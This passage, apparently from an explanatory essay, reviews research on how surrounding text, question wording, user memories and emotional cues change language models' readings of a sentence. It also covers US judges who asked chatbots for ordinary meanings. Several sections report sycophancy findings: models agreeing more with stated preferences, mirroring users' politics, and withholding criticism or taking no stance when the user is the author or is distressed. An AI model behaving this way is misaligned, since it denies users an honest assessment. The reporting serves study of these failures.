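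The supplement, *Crowd-sourced Text Analysis* (2015), describes a smaller experiment on 120 individual sentences whose correct codes the researchers had settled beforehand. Six experts and 30 master's students coded them with and without neighbouring sentences, and with and without the manifesto's title. Showing two sentences on either side roughly halved the odds that a coder would miss a sentence's economic content. Most other effects of neighbouring sentences on the choice of policy area were too uncertain to support a conclusion. Showing the title, which reveals the party, more than tripled the odds that a coder would find economic policy in a sentence that had none. Benoit and colleagues therefore kept the neighbouring sentences and hid the title, and someone pasting text into a chatbot can do the same.

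### Length as a problem in itself

Extra text can distract a model or cause it to miss the useful line. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, looked for harm that remains even when the model has found everything it needs.

In one study, researchers took short problems in arithmetic, general knowledge and programming, and split each into the facts and the question. They inserted up to 30,000 *tokens* of unrelated essays between the two. Tokens are the pieces of words that a model processes, and 30,000 of them make roughly 22,000 English words. In a separate test, they asked the model to repeat the facts and the question word for word. At full length, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B repeated 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, but its accuracy at solving them still fell by 24.2%. Across the experiments, the losses ranged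 from 13.9% to 85%.

Du and colleagues then removed the other explanations one at a time, using Llama and a small Mistral model:

| Change to the long input | Accuracy lost with 30,000 tokens of filler |
|---|---|
| Blank spaces in place of the essays | 7 to 48 points |
| Blank spaces first, then the facts right next to the question | Up to 20 points |
| Filler masked, so that the model can use only the facts and the question | 7.9 to 50 points |

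The masked version is the most informative because the model can use exactly the same words as in the short problem, only further apart, so neither distraction nor a failed search can explain the loss. Du and colleagues connect the loss to earlier findings that training leaves models with a bias about where in the input the relevant words will be.

Larger commercial models were less affected. With 30,000 blank spaces, GPT-4o lost 7 points on arithmetic word problems, 1 point on general knowledge and none on simple sums. Google's Gemini 2.0 improved on the word problems. Claude's results include a 67.6-point drop on general knowledge, but they are hard to interpret because they also give identical figures for two unrelated tasks, which looks like a copying error.

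Their remedy is to have the model recite the relevant parts of the long text, then answer from a new, short prompt that contains only those parts and the question. With about 26,000 tokens of essays added as filler, this raised the small Mistral model's score on the arithmetic problems from 35.5% to 66.7%. Some of that gain is unrelated to length, because the same method raised the score from 70.6% to 76.2% without filler. On an established test of long documents, GPT-4o gained up to 4 points.

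The method works only if the model recites the relevant facts in the first step. In these arithmetic problems, those facts are obvious. With Report B, the model would have to recognise that "Time allowed only two tests" bears on the sentence about deception. If it left that line out, it would again read the sentence in isolation in the second step, and the user might believe that it had considered the whole report.

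Length is unlikely to explain why the prompted models did worse in Yeste and Rosso's experiment. The articles were about a thousand tokens long, well below the shortest filler that Du and colleagues tried. It seems more likely that neighbouring sentences influenced the labels.

### Newer models

Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, found that models that write out their reasoning before answering tend to reason less when the input is long, although more reasoning could in principle help them compensate. They gave five recent models olympiad-level mathematics problems, first alone and then after a long stretch of Shakespeare's plays. Gemini 3 Flash dropped only from 82.8% to 80.3%, while gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, dropped from 73.8% to 64.0% and wrote about half as much reasoning. On a set of hard science questions, Gemini's score didn't change and gpt-oss-120b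 lost almost 21 points.

The missing reasoning mostly consisted of checking answers. In one model, the reasoning before the first candidate answer shrank by 12%, and the reasoning after it by 36%. Rodionov and colleagues also cut off the last few words of nearly finished reasoning and let the model continue. The model ended its reasoning there 21% of the time when it saw only the problem, and 46% of the time after 16,000 tokens of extra text. When it mentioned the Shakespeare text at all, it called it irrelevant. So a model can correctly dismiss extra text and still check its answer less. With an ambiguous sentence, less checking may lead the model to miss another reading.

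Other tests from 2026 also show that models still lose accuracy on long inputs, though how much they lose varies widely. *ATLAS* (2026) compared 26 models on inputs from 8,000 to a million tokens. Most declined gradually up to 128,000 tokens, then some fell sharply. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, lost 12 points between 128,000 and 256,000. Models that reason before answering declined less. In *CL-bench* (2026), every model did worse with longer contexts, and extra reasoning effort helped most at the greater lengths. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash are both about a year old, so today's strongest models may lose less.

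The effect of a longer text also depends on the task. In *LEAPS* (2026), models stayed fairly reliable at recalling a fact as the input grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, but got steadily worse at tracking things that change along the way. A model may find the number of tests in a long report and still lose track of which system "the model" refers to in each chapter. *General Decision Models* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 lost accuracy between 4,000 and 16,000 tokens and made the least use of evidence in the middle of the text, where a report's caveats may well appear.

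Some of the drop in accuracy that people attribute to length comes from harder questions, since long documents often require more steps of reasoning. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) found that text length and proof length lowered accuracy by comparable amounts when varied separately. In its earlier puzzles, text length had seemed to explain nearly all of the drop, but longer texts in those puzzles always required longer proofs. *ProgramDistill* (2026) found that programming tasks with more interdependent repairs were harder for AI agents even among runs with inputs of similar length.

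A news article or a three-page safety report is short by all these standards, so its length is a poor reason to paste in only one sentence. Length is a more serious concern for a report of several hundred pages, where the line about the two tests could be anywhere.

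## How the question and the person asking change the answer

The wording of a question and any signs of the user's opinion can change a model's answer, no matter how much of a report the user pastes in. Describing the same fact in positive or negative terms can also change the answer. For example, if a system deceived users in one test out of a hundred, a safety report could describe it as honest in 99% of tests or deceptive in 1% of them.

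### Questions that assume an answer

A model can answer yes or no to "Is this sentence misleading?", but "How does this sentence mislead readers?" presupposes that the sentence is misleading. Any direct answer to the second question accepts the accusation, so a model that doubts it has to challenge the question. *ELEPHANT* (2025), a study of sycophancy, gives the example "How do I approach my difficult coworker?", where a model can side with the user by accepting that the coworker is difficult. Tests that compare a model's answer with a stated belief and a known fact miss this, because the user never states the belief.

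Leading questions are common in practice. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025) found many in real conversations with chatbots about medical treatments. A high share of the leading questions it examined asked about treatments that might be inappropriate.

People also lead more openly, by adding "right?" to a statement. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, measured the effect on 106 models, using 20 personal choices such as whether to name a cat Luna or Willow. Both options were always defensible, and Parikh asked about each in turn so that a model's own preference would cancel out. The models could reply only "yes" or "no". These are the average shares of "yes" for three ways of asking and three endings:

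| Way of asking | Neutral question | "..., right?" | "..., maybe?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is Luna the better choice?" | 48% | 41% | 68% |
| The same question, after naming both options | 31% | 29% | 59% |
| "Should I go with Luna?" | 71% | 54% | 75% |

A sycophantic model should agree more when the user adds "right?". With the first way of asking, the word raised agreement in some older models, by 4 points in GPT-3.5 Turbo and 7 points in Claude 3 Haiku, but lowered it by 28 points in GPT-6.1 Sol and 39 points in Claude Sonnet 5.5.

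When the user wrote "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?", agreement rose in 105 of the 106 models, by an average of 24 points. That message reveals the user's preference at least as clearly as "right?" does, so the newer models' results with "right?" don't show that they have learned to resist leading questions. Parikh concludes that the models are responding to particular wording, and warns that a test built on "right?" could make a model look free of sycophancy when it isn't. The effect of a stated preference also fits earlier work by Dubois and colleagues, cited by Parikh, which found that sycophancy increased as users went from asking to stating to insisting.

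The neutral questions are just as important for someone who wants an unbiased reading. None of the three pushes the model towards Luna, yet the share of "yes" answers ranges from 31% to 71%. A model that always preferred one of the two names would say "yes" half the time. At 71%, the models must have approved both names in at least 42% of cases, which is reasonable if "Should I go with Luna?" only means "Is Luna good enough?" Similarly, "Is this sentence misleading?" and "Could this sentence mislead someone?" both sound neutral, but much less is needed for a "yes" to the second. Judges who ask a model about the ordinary meaning of a phrase also have to choose a question format.

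Parikh's questions have no right answer, and a "no" could also be a refusal to choose. The ending of the question may matter less to a model that can see all of Report B, because it has evidence to go on. A model that sees only the target sentence has less evidence, so its situation is closer to answering one of Parikh's questions.

### The same content in positive and negative words

A *framing effect* occurs when presenting the same content differently changes the answer. *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?* (2023) reports an early test in which ChatGPT rated a medicine's efficacy on a scale from 1 to 7. It gave a 5 in all 11 trials with a positive description and a 4 in all 11 with a negative one. People's ratings showed a similar gap, averaging 5.2 and 4.6.

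Classic experiments like this are a poor guide to newer models, which may have read about them. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) gave OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b the textbook choice between a sure outcome and a gamble, described in terms of gains or losses. Without a label identifying the experiment, the model nearly always took the sure option under either wording. With the label, the wording affected its choices, and the effect reversed when the model also had to play a persona. The result is tentative because the researchers used only one scenario of each kind, but it suggests that a model's score on a famous test may reveal little about how it reads an ordinary document.

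*DeFrame* (2026) gives an example closer to the problem of an isolated sentence. Barbara and Richard stay behind after a party, and the story doesn't describe how either behaves. A model chose Richard when asked who was acting calmly and reasonably. When the question was negative, asking who was acting irrationally, it answered that this was undetermined, which is the right answer to both questions.

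A user can check for this by asking both "Does this show that the system is honest?" and "Does this show that the system is deceptive?" about the target sentence. Report B shows neither. A model that answers "yes" to the first and "there isn't enough information" to the second has applied two standards of evidence.

In *Comparing the Framing Effect in Humans and LLMs on Naturally Occurring Texts*, Lior, Naccache and Stanovsky (2025) took 1,000 clearly positive or negative statements from Amazon reviews and had GPT-4 add a clause with the opposite sentiment to each. For example, GPT-4 might follow "I won the highest prize" with "although I lost all my friends on the way". Five people and eleven models judged whether each result was positive or negative overall.

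The models' changes of verdict correlated with people's, at 0.52 for GPT-3.5 and higher for the others. People and all the models except GPT-4o changed their verdicts more when a negative statement gained a positive clause than when a positive statement gained a negative one. But a clause about losing one's friends adds new information, so a reader who changes the verdict may be right to do so. By the stricter definition, most of this is an effect of surrounding text, not a framing effect.

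Another part of the study comes closer to the strict definition. When the researchers paraphrased the sentences without changing the facts, the models kept just over 70% of their positive and negative labels. The rest became neutral or flipped to the opposite. That is a large shift, since paraphrasing should not change the labels, although some paraphrases may have altered the tone slightly.

GPT-5-mini, the newest OpenAI model in the study, also weighed some caveats differently from people. All five people took "I love it! But it's too expensive" as positive overall, but the model gave more weight to the complaint. When a grave statement about childhood abuse was followed by a remark on resilience, the positive ending swayed people but not the model. These cases show that a model can read both clauses and still weigh them differently than people do. However, they are selected cases from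 product reviews, so they don't show how a model would treat "We found no evidence that the model deceived users, although time allowed only two tests."

### A paragraph about a table

Irrelevant text can also change a model's answer. In *Quantifying the Influence of Irrelevant Contexts on Political Opinions Produced by LLMs*, D'Avenia and Basile (2025) used the Political Compass Test, a 62-statement questionnaire that scores people from −10 to 10 on an economic scale and a social scale. Before each statement, they inserted the first paragraph of a Wikipedia article about an everyday object, a genre of music or an American president. Each model answered in free text, under 40 combinations of question wording and instructions discouraging refusal.

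These are the average shifts for a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B that other developers had altered to refuse less. Positive numbers mean further right on the economic scale and more authoritarian on the social scale.

| Paragraph added | Economic shift | Social shift |
|---|---|---|
| Table | +1.19 | +0.33 (not significant) |
| Bottle | +1.07 | +0.35 (not significant) |
| Gospel music | +0.58 (not significant) | +1.46 |
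| Jazz | +0.07 (not significant) | −0.17 (not significant) |
| Donald Trump | +5.25 | +3.01 |

One point is a noticeable difference on this test, whose publishers placed Trump and Hillary Clinton only about one point apart on the economic scale in 2016. The model's answers hint at how the paragraphs influenced them. In one it introduced itself as a sink, and in another it compared the purpose of a sink to the priorities of an economic system.

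Rephrasing the question typically moved this model's economic score nearly as far as the paragraph about a table did. The published variance between question wordings on the economic scale is 0.647, or a standard deviation of about 0.8 points.

D'Avenia and Basile tested two small models, each in original and altered versions, and everyday objects had little effect on the one from Mistral. They also used only one paragraph per object, so something particular to the table article could have caused the effect in the other model. The study is therefore weak evidence that a current chatbot would give different political answers after a conversation about furniture. It's still a reason to ask about a disputed sentence in a new chat instead of at the end of a long one on other subjects.

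### What the model has learned about the user

*PersistBench* searched for stored memories that would provoke failures, while *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) collected ordinary histories. For two weeks, 38 American college students asked a chatbot running GPT-4.1 Mini whatever they normally would, averaging 90 queries each. The researchers then gave five models requests for personal advice, with and without these histories, and had another model judge whether each reply was overly agreeable.

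A memory profile, which condenses the history into facts about the user, had the largest effect on three of the models, raising excessive agreement by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% in GPT-4.1 Mini. In Llama 4 Scout, the conversations themselves raised it by 25%, but the profile had no significant effect. Neither had a significant effect on GPT-5.1, so the problem isn't inevitable.

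Even artificial conversations that contained no information about the participant raised agreement by 15% in Llama 4 Scout and 9% in Gemini 2.5 Pro. Deleting personal details from a chat may therefore not be enough to prevent this.

Jain and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini explain political topics, and asked the students how far each explanation reflected their own views. The models mirrored a student's views more only when they could infer those views from the history. The students judged Claude's inferences about their politics at least somewhat accurate in 45% of cases, and GPT-4.1 Mini's in 71%. Where the inferences were accurate, mirroring rose by about 0.25 to 0.5 points on a four-point scale.

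A user can therefore get a slanted explanation without mentioning politics in the current prompt. Someone whose earlier chats criticise AI companies might get a more suspicious reading of Report A's sentence than someone who works at an AI company, even though both pasted in the same report. The students rated how well the explanations matched their views, not how accurate they were, so an explanation that mirrors a user's views isn't necessarily wrong.

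The question can reveal what the user wants even without any history. *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026) pairs requests for reassurance, such as one from a user who doesn't want to look ridiculous, with requests for assessment, such as whether an outfit fits the dress code. The researchers also altered the internal activity of two models. The more they strengthened the assumption that the user wanted emotional support, the more validating the answers became. Strengthening the assumption that the user was right had no such consistent effect. On that evidence, "I'm worried that my sentence is misleading" may get a kinder answer than "Assess whether this sentence is misleading", even if the model makes no assumption about who is right.

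### "My sentence" and "this sentence"

The person asking about a passage is sometimes its author. In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects a model's response. They took 200 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Seven models first commented on "the narrator's actions", then received the same post as an ordinary message from the user.

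In one post, a juror recognises the defendant as a bully from college, tells nobody and pushes for a conviction. A model called the juror's conduct highly unethical. When the user was the juror, the model gently suggested that disclosing the connection might have been better. When it was also told that the user was sad, it called the user's satisfaction understandable.

Between 27.7% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 46.3% (Llama 3.3 70B) of the critical verdicts on the posts disappeared when the narrator was the user. Changes in the other direction were rare. But the first prompt asked for an evaluation and the second contained only the post, so a model may have withheld criticism partly because nobody had asked for it. The first verdict was also the majority of five answers, while the second came from only one.

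The test of emotional context is cleaner because it changes only what the model is told about the user's mood. Telling the model that the user had been lonely increased the loss of critical verdicts by an average of 12.9 percentage points. Distress added 10.3 points and joy 7.8, so good moods also had an effect, though a somewhat smaller one.

When Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with 400 posts of unpopular opinions, models that had disagreed with an opinion rarely switched to endorsing it. They more often stopped taking a position. When the prompt described the user as angry, GPT-4o's rate of moving from disagreement to no stance rose by 63.2 points. Li and colleagues call this *evasive sycophancy*. It is a particular problem for people who want a neutral reading, because an answer that avoids criticism can look balanced.

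Claude Sonnet 4.5's verdicts changed little when the system prompt described the user's mood, but its share of critical verdicts fell by 16 more points when users themselves mentioned being distressed. An author who wants an honest opinion of "We found no evidence that the model deceived users" would do better to present it as a sentence in a report, without saying who wrote it or how they feel about the dispute. Users on either side of the dispute can leave out their role in it for the same reason.

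### Summaries that change the tone

When a report is too long to paste in, a user may have a model summarise it and supply the summary as context for the disputed sentence. The summary can introduce a slant. Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, had models summarise news interviews and Amazon reviews, and found that the summary's sentiment differed from the source's in 26.42% of cases.

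Most of the changes were mild. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), an earlier version of the study, breaks them down by direction. For Amazon reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral. For interviews, negative sources most often became neutral, but a fair number of neutral ones became negative. No model turned more than 2.2% of its summaries from negative to positive.

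One peer reviewer of that earlier work pointed out that Alessa and colleagues had no human summaries for comparison, so nobody could tell whether people would do better. The reviewer also argued that a change in emphasis may be reasonable editorial judgement. The researchers replied that all parts of an interview are equally valid. The area chair, who oversaw the reviews, answered that, if so, there would be no point in summarising one.

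Reviewers also questioned the use of GPT-4o-mini to label sentiment, especially because it had to choose one label for texts that mix praise and criticism. The researchers answered that its labels matched the star ratings of 500 reviews 92% of the time. But if the labeller made independent errors on 8% of sources and 8% of summaries, about 15% of perfectly faithful summaries would seem to have changed sentiment. That is close to the two Llama models' rates for Amazon reviews in the earlier version, 14.5% and 14.9%. The errors probably aren't independent, since a confusing review tends to produce a confusing summary, but some of the 26.42% is likely to come from labelling errors.

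Another objection was that the researchers hadn't tested whether the changes affect anyone's decisions, so they added an experiment. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 70 people read either original product reviews or model-written summaries. They said they would buy the product in 84% of cases after reading summaries and 52% after reading the originals. That is a gap of 32 percentage points, or a relative increase of about 62%, though the university describes it as customers being 32% more likely to buy.

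The researchers chose summaries with extreme changes, in which a neutral or negative review had become positive. The experiment therefore shows that a badly distorted summary can change a decision, but it doesn't measure the effect of a typical summary. Most of the models were small, and the only commercial one was GPT-3.5 Turbo, so current models may distort reviews less.

A neutral-sounding summary can mislead too. *First Impressions* (2026) cites a study in which AI summaries led readers to think that polarised discussions were balanced. Models can also pick up a slant from what they read. In *LLMs Struggle to Rank Products Robustly*, persuasive framing in comparison articles changed how all seven models tested, including GPT-5.4, ranked products.

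A model might summarise Report B as "The authors tested the system for deception and found none", which is true and has no obvious slant but omits the two tests. Having the model recite the relevant passages, as Du and colleagues did, would keep the original wording but could still miss the line about the two tests.

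## Courts that ask models for the ordinary meaning of a phrase

Some American judges have asked chatbots about the words at issue in a case and printed the questions and answers in their opinions. These opinions give examples of isolated readings used in real disputes, where the full document and both sides' arguments are also on record.

Many US judges begin with a text's *ordinary meaning*, which is how ordinary speakers of American English would understand it, unless there is a clear sign that the writers meant something technical. They reason that ordinary people have to follow laws and contracts, so the words should mean what those people take them to mean. To find this meaning, judges rely on their own sense of the language, dictionaries, and occasionally surveys or large collections of text.

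Each side in a lawsuit offers the definition that suits it, and cynics suspect judges of picking whichever dictionary supports the result they want. A model given only the disputed word has no information about the parties, so it can't tailor its definition to favor either side.

### A trampoline and the word "landscaping"

In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.* (2024), the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit had to decide whether an insurer should cover James Snell, a contractor, for a child's injury at an in-ground trampoline he had installed. His policy covered "landscaping" but didn't define the word.

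Judge Kevin Newsom agreed with the court's decision but wrote a separate opinion about his research into the word "landscaping." The dictionaries left him unsure whether landscaping has to be natural or has to improve a property's appearance. The trampoline in the photographs didn't look like landscaping to him, but he couldn't explain why and distrusted his gut reaction. One of his clerks then asked ChatGPT, "What is the ordinary meaning of 'landscaping'?" It described landscaping as altering the visible features of an area of land for aesthetic or practical purposes, and its examples included paths, fences and water features.

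This matched Newsom's own impression, but he didn't want to accept it just for that reason. So he also asked ChatGPT, "Is installing an in-ground trampoline 'landscaping'?" ChatGPT replied that it can be. Google's Bard defined the word similarly but said the answer about the trampoline depends on whether one defines landscaping broadly or narrowly. Newsom concluded that Snell's work "just might be landscaping". The work included a retaining wall and a decorative wooden cap, which Newsom didn't mention when he asked about the trampoline.

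In hindsight, Newsom thought he should have asked only for the general definition. In his view, a model is most useful as a kind of dictionary, and the judge should apply the definition to the facts.

In his application for the policy, Snell had denied doing any "recreational or playground equipment construction or erection", and Alabama law makes the application part of the policy. The court decided the case on that denial, so it never had to settle what "landscaping" means. Neither of Newsom's questions could have revealed the denial.

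The models' definitions may also have been less independent of the parties than they seem. Snell's brief had quoted Wikipedia's definition of landscaping, "any activity that modifies the visible features of an area of land". Bard defined it as "modifying the visible features of an area of land", and ChatGPT's wording was almost the same. The resemblance doesn't prove that either model was repeating Wikipedia, but a model trained on the web can return a definition that one side has already put before the court, even without being given that side's brief.

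Newsom found a different weakness when he asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "toboggan". It described only a sled, although the word can also mean a knitted cap, chiefly in the South and Midland of the United States. The Eleventh Circuit hears appeals from Alabama, Florida and Georgia, so the model's default reading left out a sense that people in the court's region might use. Newsom advised adding context to the question where it matters.

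### Thirty answers about "physically restrained"

Newsom returned to the subject a few months later in *United States v. Deleon*, another Eleventh Circuit case (2024). Deleon had pointed a gun at a cashier during a robbery, and federal sentencing guidelines call for a tougher sentence if a robber "physically restrained" a victim. The court's earlier decisions required it to uphold the tougher sentence, though Newsom thought those decisions were wrong.

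Newsom knew of no reputable dictionary that defines the whole phrase "physically restrained". His colleague Judge Rosenbaum had looked up the two words separately and combined the definitions. Newsom thought this worked here but pointed out that it would fail for a phrase like "white noise". He thought language models were particularly good with multi-word phrases.

He asked ChatGPT and then Claude, "What is the ordinary meaning of 'physically restrained'?" When he asked Claude again, the answer was slightly different, which worried him because a printed dictionary doesn't change from one minute to the next. He then asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini the same question ten times each, each time in a new chat. The new chats also fixed a flaw in his first repetition, which he had typed into the same conversation as the original question.

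The 30 answers varied in length and examples, but Newsom found a "common core". All of them involved tangible force, applied either by someone's body or by an object such as handcuffs. He compared the variation to the differences among answers from people stopped on the street, and decided that it made the models a more believable guide to ordinary speech.

Newsom had tested whether the models' answers stayed the same across repeated runs, but not across different wordings of the question. The 30 answers from three models are also not equivalent to a survey of 30 people, because each model's ten answers come from the same training and all three models may share a default reading.

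The common core supports Deleon, who never touched or tied up the cashier, but it is less helpful in closer cases. One of Claude's answers listed blocking someone's path as a form of physical restraint. Rosenbaum cites two decisions by other courts that approved the tougher sentence for robbers who used guns and also blocked a victim's path or the doors.

Newsom's question also left out the surrounding text. The notes to the guidelines explain the phrase with the examples "tied, bound, or locked up", but judges who considered these notes still read the phrase differently. Rosenbaum applied the legal principle that neighbouring words narrow a word's meaning, and concluded that any other form of restraint must be physical too. An earlier decision of the same court had taken the words "such as", which introduce the examples, as a reason to read the phrase broadly.

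### A dog in a hot car

Judge Deahl of the D.C. Court of Appeals put much more of the case into the prompt when he dissented in *Ross v United States* (2025). Niya Ross had left her dog, Cinnamon, in a parked car for an hour and twenty minutes when it was 98°F (37°C) outside. A trial court convicted her of animal cruelty, but the majority on appeal found too little evidence that the dog had been in danger. Deahl thought the danger was common knowledge.

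Deahl was therefore asking about a fact, not the meaning of a phrase. He gave the outside temperature and the length of time, said the windows were down a few inches, and asked whether leaving a dog in the car is harmful. ChatGPT answered with a clear yes. Three law clerks asked it the same question, and each got an answer that began with "Yes".

Unlike Newsom, Deahl also asked ChatGPT about a second case for comparison. In that older case, the court had overturned a conviction for leaving a German shepherd outside for about five hours at roughly 25°F (−4°C). ChatGPT's answer amounted to "it depends", according to an excerpt from the dissent published by The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog. That makes it less likely that ChatGPT would have answered yes to every question about a dog in bad weather.

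The majority replied with an example from an earlier case, in which the court had ruled that prosecutors hadn't proved that a stolen 2002 Dodge Intrepid was worth at least $1,000. The majority asked ChatGPT what such a car would have been worth in 2012, and ChatGPT estimated $3,000 to $5,000. The majority concluded that ChatGPT can sound certain about something that the court considers unproven. But ChatGPT had also said that the price would depend on the car's mileage and mechanical condition, and the evidence missing from the earlier case included the car's mileage and maintenance history.

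Even when a question includes facts, the answer depends on who chose them. The majority relied on signs that the car was in the shade and on an animal control officer's statement that Cinnamon "looked fine" after about forty minutes inside. Deahl described a car facing directly into the sun and a dog panting heavily. The prompt included none of these details, so ChatGPT's "yes" could not resolve the judges' disagreement.

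Deahl didn't treat ChatGPT as a good measure of common knowledge, since it can also name the forty-first element of the periodic table. Judge Howard, who sided with the majority, approved of both uses because the judges had weighed the answers and made the decision themselves. But Howard warned that a judge who uploads briefs to a tool that trains on them could reveal who is hearing a case. Howard advised judges and staff to find out what data a tool collects before using it. The local courts had already set up an AI task force, on which Howard sits.

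### Arguments for and against asking

Newsom mainly argues that models should be good at predicting how people use words because they learn from an enormous range of writing, including novels, dissertations, gossip magazines and comment threads. They also cost little or nothing to use. A survey of the public might be a better guide, but few courts have the time or money for one. A judge can also publish the exact question and answer, while judges who cite dictionaries rarely explain why they chose one definition over another.

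Even if a court publishes the question it asked, others may be unable to repeat the test, because companies replace their models. Google had already replaced Bard by the time Newsom's opinion on "landscaping" came out.

Newsom himself raises several objections. Nobody outside the companies knows exactly which texts the models learned from, and those texts probably underrepresent people with less internet access. A law's words keep the meaning they had when lawmakers adopted it, so a model that learned mostly from the modern web may misread a law from 1868. Asking for one answer also hides the model's uncertainty, so he suggests asking for a confidence level or repeating the question and counting how often each answer appears. Counting helps only if the answers vary, and a model may give the same answer every time even when the phrase is ambiguous.

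Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) argue in *Not ready for the bench* that when a model gives a plausible answer about a word's meaning, it is probably drawing on dictionary definitions, textbooks and online discussions of language rather than analysing how people use the word. If so, a model adds less to a dictionary than Newsom supposes, and it is unsurprising that the chatbots' definitions of "landscaping" resemble Wikipedia's.

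*Generative Gap Filling* (2026), an article on contracts, objects to judges running such queries on their own. It proposes that the parties introduce model output as evidence, so that each side can challenge the other's before the judge weighs it. Each side would choose its own prompts, which gives up some of the isolation that made the model attractive, but the other side could point out what a prompt had left out, such as the shade in Ross's case. Practising lawyers have also taken up Newsom's idea. Colorado Lawyer's *The Plain and Ordinary Meaning of Insurance Contracts* calls his opinion on "landscaping" remarkable and lucid, and describes the models as useful but subject to error and bias.

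### Nine ways to ask about the same policy

Purushothama and colleagues tested whether models give consistent answers to questions like the one about the trampoline. They used 138 short stories about insurance claims, each with the relevant policy wording. In one, a car policy covers accessories "while in or on the car", and an accident damages the driver's GPS navigator. The model had to say whether the policy covers the loss, based only on how ordinary speakers would understand a particular word, such as "accessory".

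The researchers asked about each story in nine ways. Some versions changed only the order of the possible answers, from "yes or no" to "no or yes". Others asked whether the driver is *not* covered, whether the model agrees or disagrees with a statement, or which of two lettered options is right. The facts and the policy never changed, so a consistent model would reach the same conclusion all nine times.

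They tested 15 models, 14 of them open models with up to 70 billion parameters and the other OpenAI's GPT-4. Across 2,070 combinations of model and story, only nine produced the same conclusion under all nine versions. Coin tosses would have produced about eight. GPT-4 did far better than the others, as this count of the 138 stories shows:

| Versions that gave the same conclusion | GPT-4 | Llama 3.3 70B | Expected from coin tosses |
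|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 9 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 of 9 | 63 | 2 | 5 |
| 7 of 9 | 57 | 78 | 19 |
| 6 of 9 | 9 | 33 | 45 |
| 5 of 9 | 4 | 25 | 68 |

GPT-4 reached the same conclusion in at least eight versions for about half of the stories, but changed it at least once for 133 of the 138. The share of stories that the Llama model judged to be covered shifted by 46 percentage points when it was asked whether it agreed that the customer was *not* covered, rather than whether it agreed that the customer was covered. The shift was 64 points in an earlier Llama 70B model that had not been trained to follow instructions.

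Some of this inconsistency comes from difficulty with negatives. Four versions produced about two thirds of the minority conclusions, and three of those four versions contained "not", "disagree" or both. People might also have trouble when asked whether they disagree that somebody isn't covered, but the people in the comparison answered only a plain question. Negatives don't explain all of the inconsistency, because even without those four versions the models were unanimous only about a third of the time.

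Even on the plain yes-or-no question, six small models each gave the same answer for at least 127 of the 138 stories, much as some models had answered "circle" regardless of the sentence. Judges are unlikely to consult any of these six.

The researchers also compared the models with 4,140 human judgements, about 30 per story. GPT-4 came closest. On the plain question, its probabilities predicted the majority's view 83% of the time, while answering "covered" every time would have been right 61% of the time. The 83% is a best case, because the researchers used the human answers to set the probability threshold for a "yes".

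Newsom recommends asking a model for a general definition. This experiment doesn't test that method, because its questions ask the model to apply a word to facts, as his question about the trampoline did. The definitions he got for "physically restrained" stayed consistent over 30 runs, while Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, cited by Purushothama and colleagues, found that models asked who should win a case could give different answers to the same prompt. A general definition may be more stable partly because it leaves the hardest step, deciding whether a trampoline fits the definition, to the judge.

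### The revised paper and newer models

Purushothama and colleagues later revised the paper and renamed it *Prompting from the bench*. They used the same 138 stories and still concluded that the evidence "spectacularly fails to meet the burden of proof". In the first version, they had warned that giving much credence to the models' conclusions is dangerous. In the revision, they warn more specifically against asking a model to settle a question of ordinary meaning, and add that judges might use models productively in other ways. The revision also includes an example in which only 17% of people thought the policy covered the loss, but GPT-4 strongly favoured "covered".

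The revised version also discusses a more favourable study by Martínez, based on real cases. GPT-4 agreed with most laypeople on 78% of the questions, and Martínez concluded that models can track the public's view at least as well as courts do. Purushothama and colleagues don't dispute the numbers but argue that judges should hesitate to trust a tool that is wrong a fifth of the time and doesn't reliably indicate when. They and Martínez disagree partly about the standard, since Martínez compares the model with judges, who also misjudge how the public understands words.

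None of the 15 models reasoned before answering. The revised paper describes a follow-up by Petersen and colleagues in which GPT-5 with reasoning gave fairly consistent answers across different wordings but still didn't match human judgements well. In *Speaking of Language*, Schneider and Anastasopoulos (2026) similarly conclude from the results so far that leading models are less sensitive to the form of the question than smaller ones, but still give some implausible answers when they have to choose between yes and no. Schneider also worked on the original experiment, so this conclusion isn't independent, and GPT-5 is no longer a leading model.

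Schneider and Anastasopoulos think that if models have a role here, it is probably to suggest arguments for and against a reading for the judge to check. Bard's answer about the trampoline came close to this. It gave a broad and a narrow definition of landscaping, with the result under each, and added that neither was right or wrong.

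## Deleting a cue compared with telling the model to ignore it

Someone who doesn't want a company's name to affect a model's reading of Report B can delete the name before pasting in the report. This is *blinding*, which means withholding a cue from the reader so that it cannot affect the answer directly. The other option is to leave the name in and add "Ignore who wrote this."

Telling the model to ignore a name is less work than deleting it and leaves the document intact, but it relies on the model to work out what it would have answered without the name. In the Austrian experiment, party names still affected models that had been told to ignore the party.

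### Sixty-five decisions about a person

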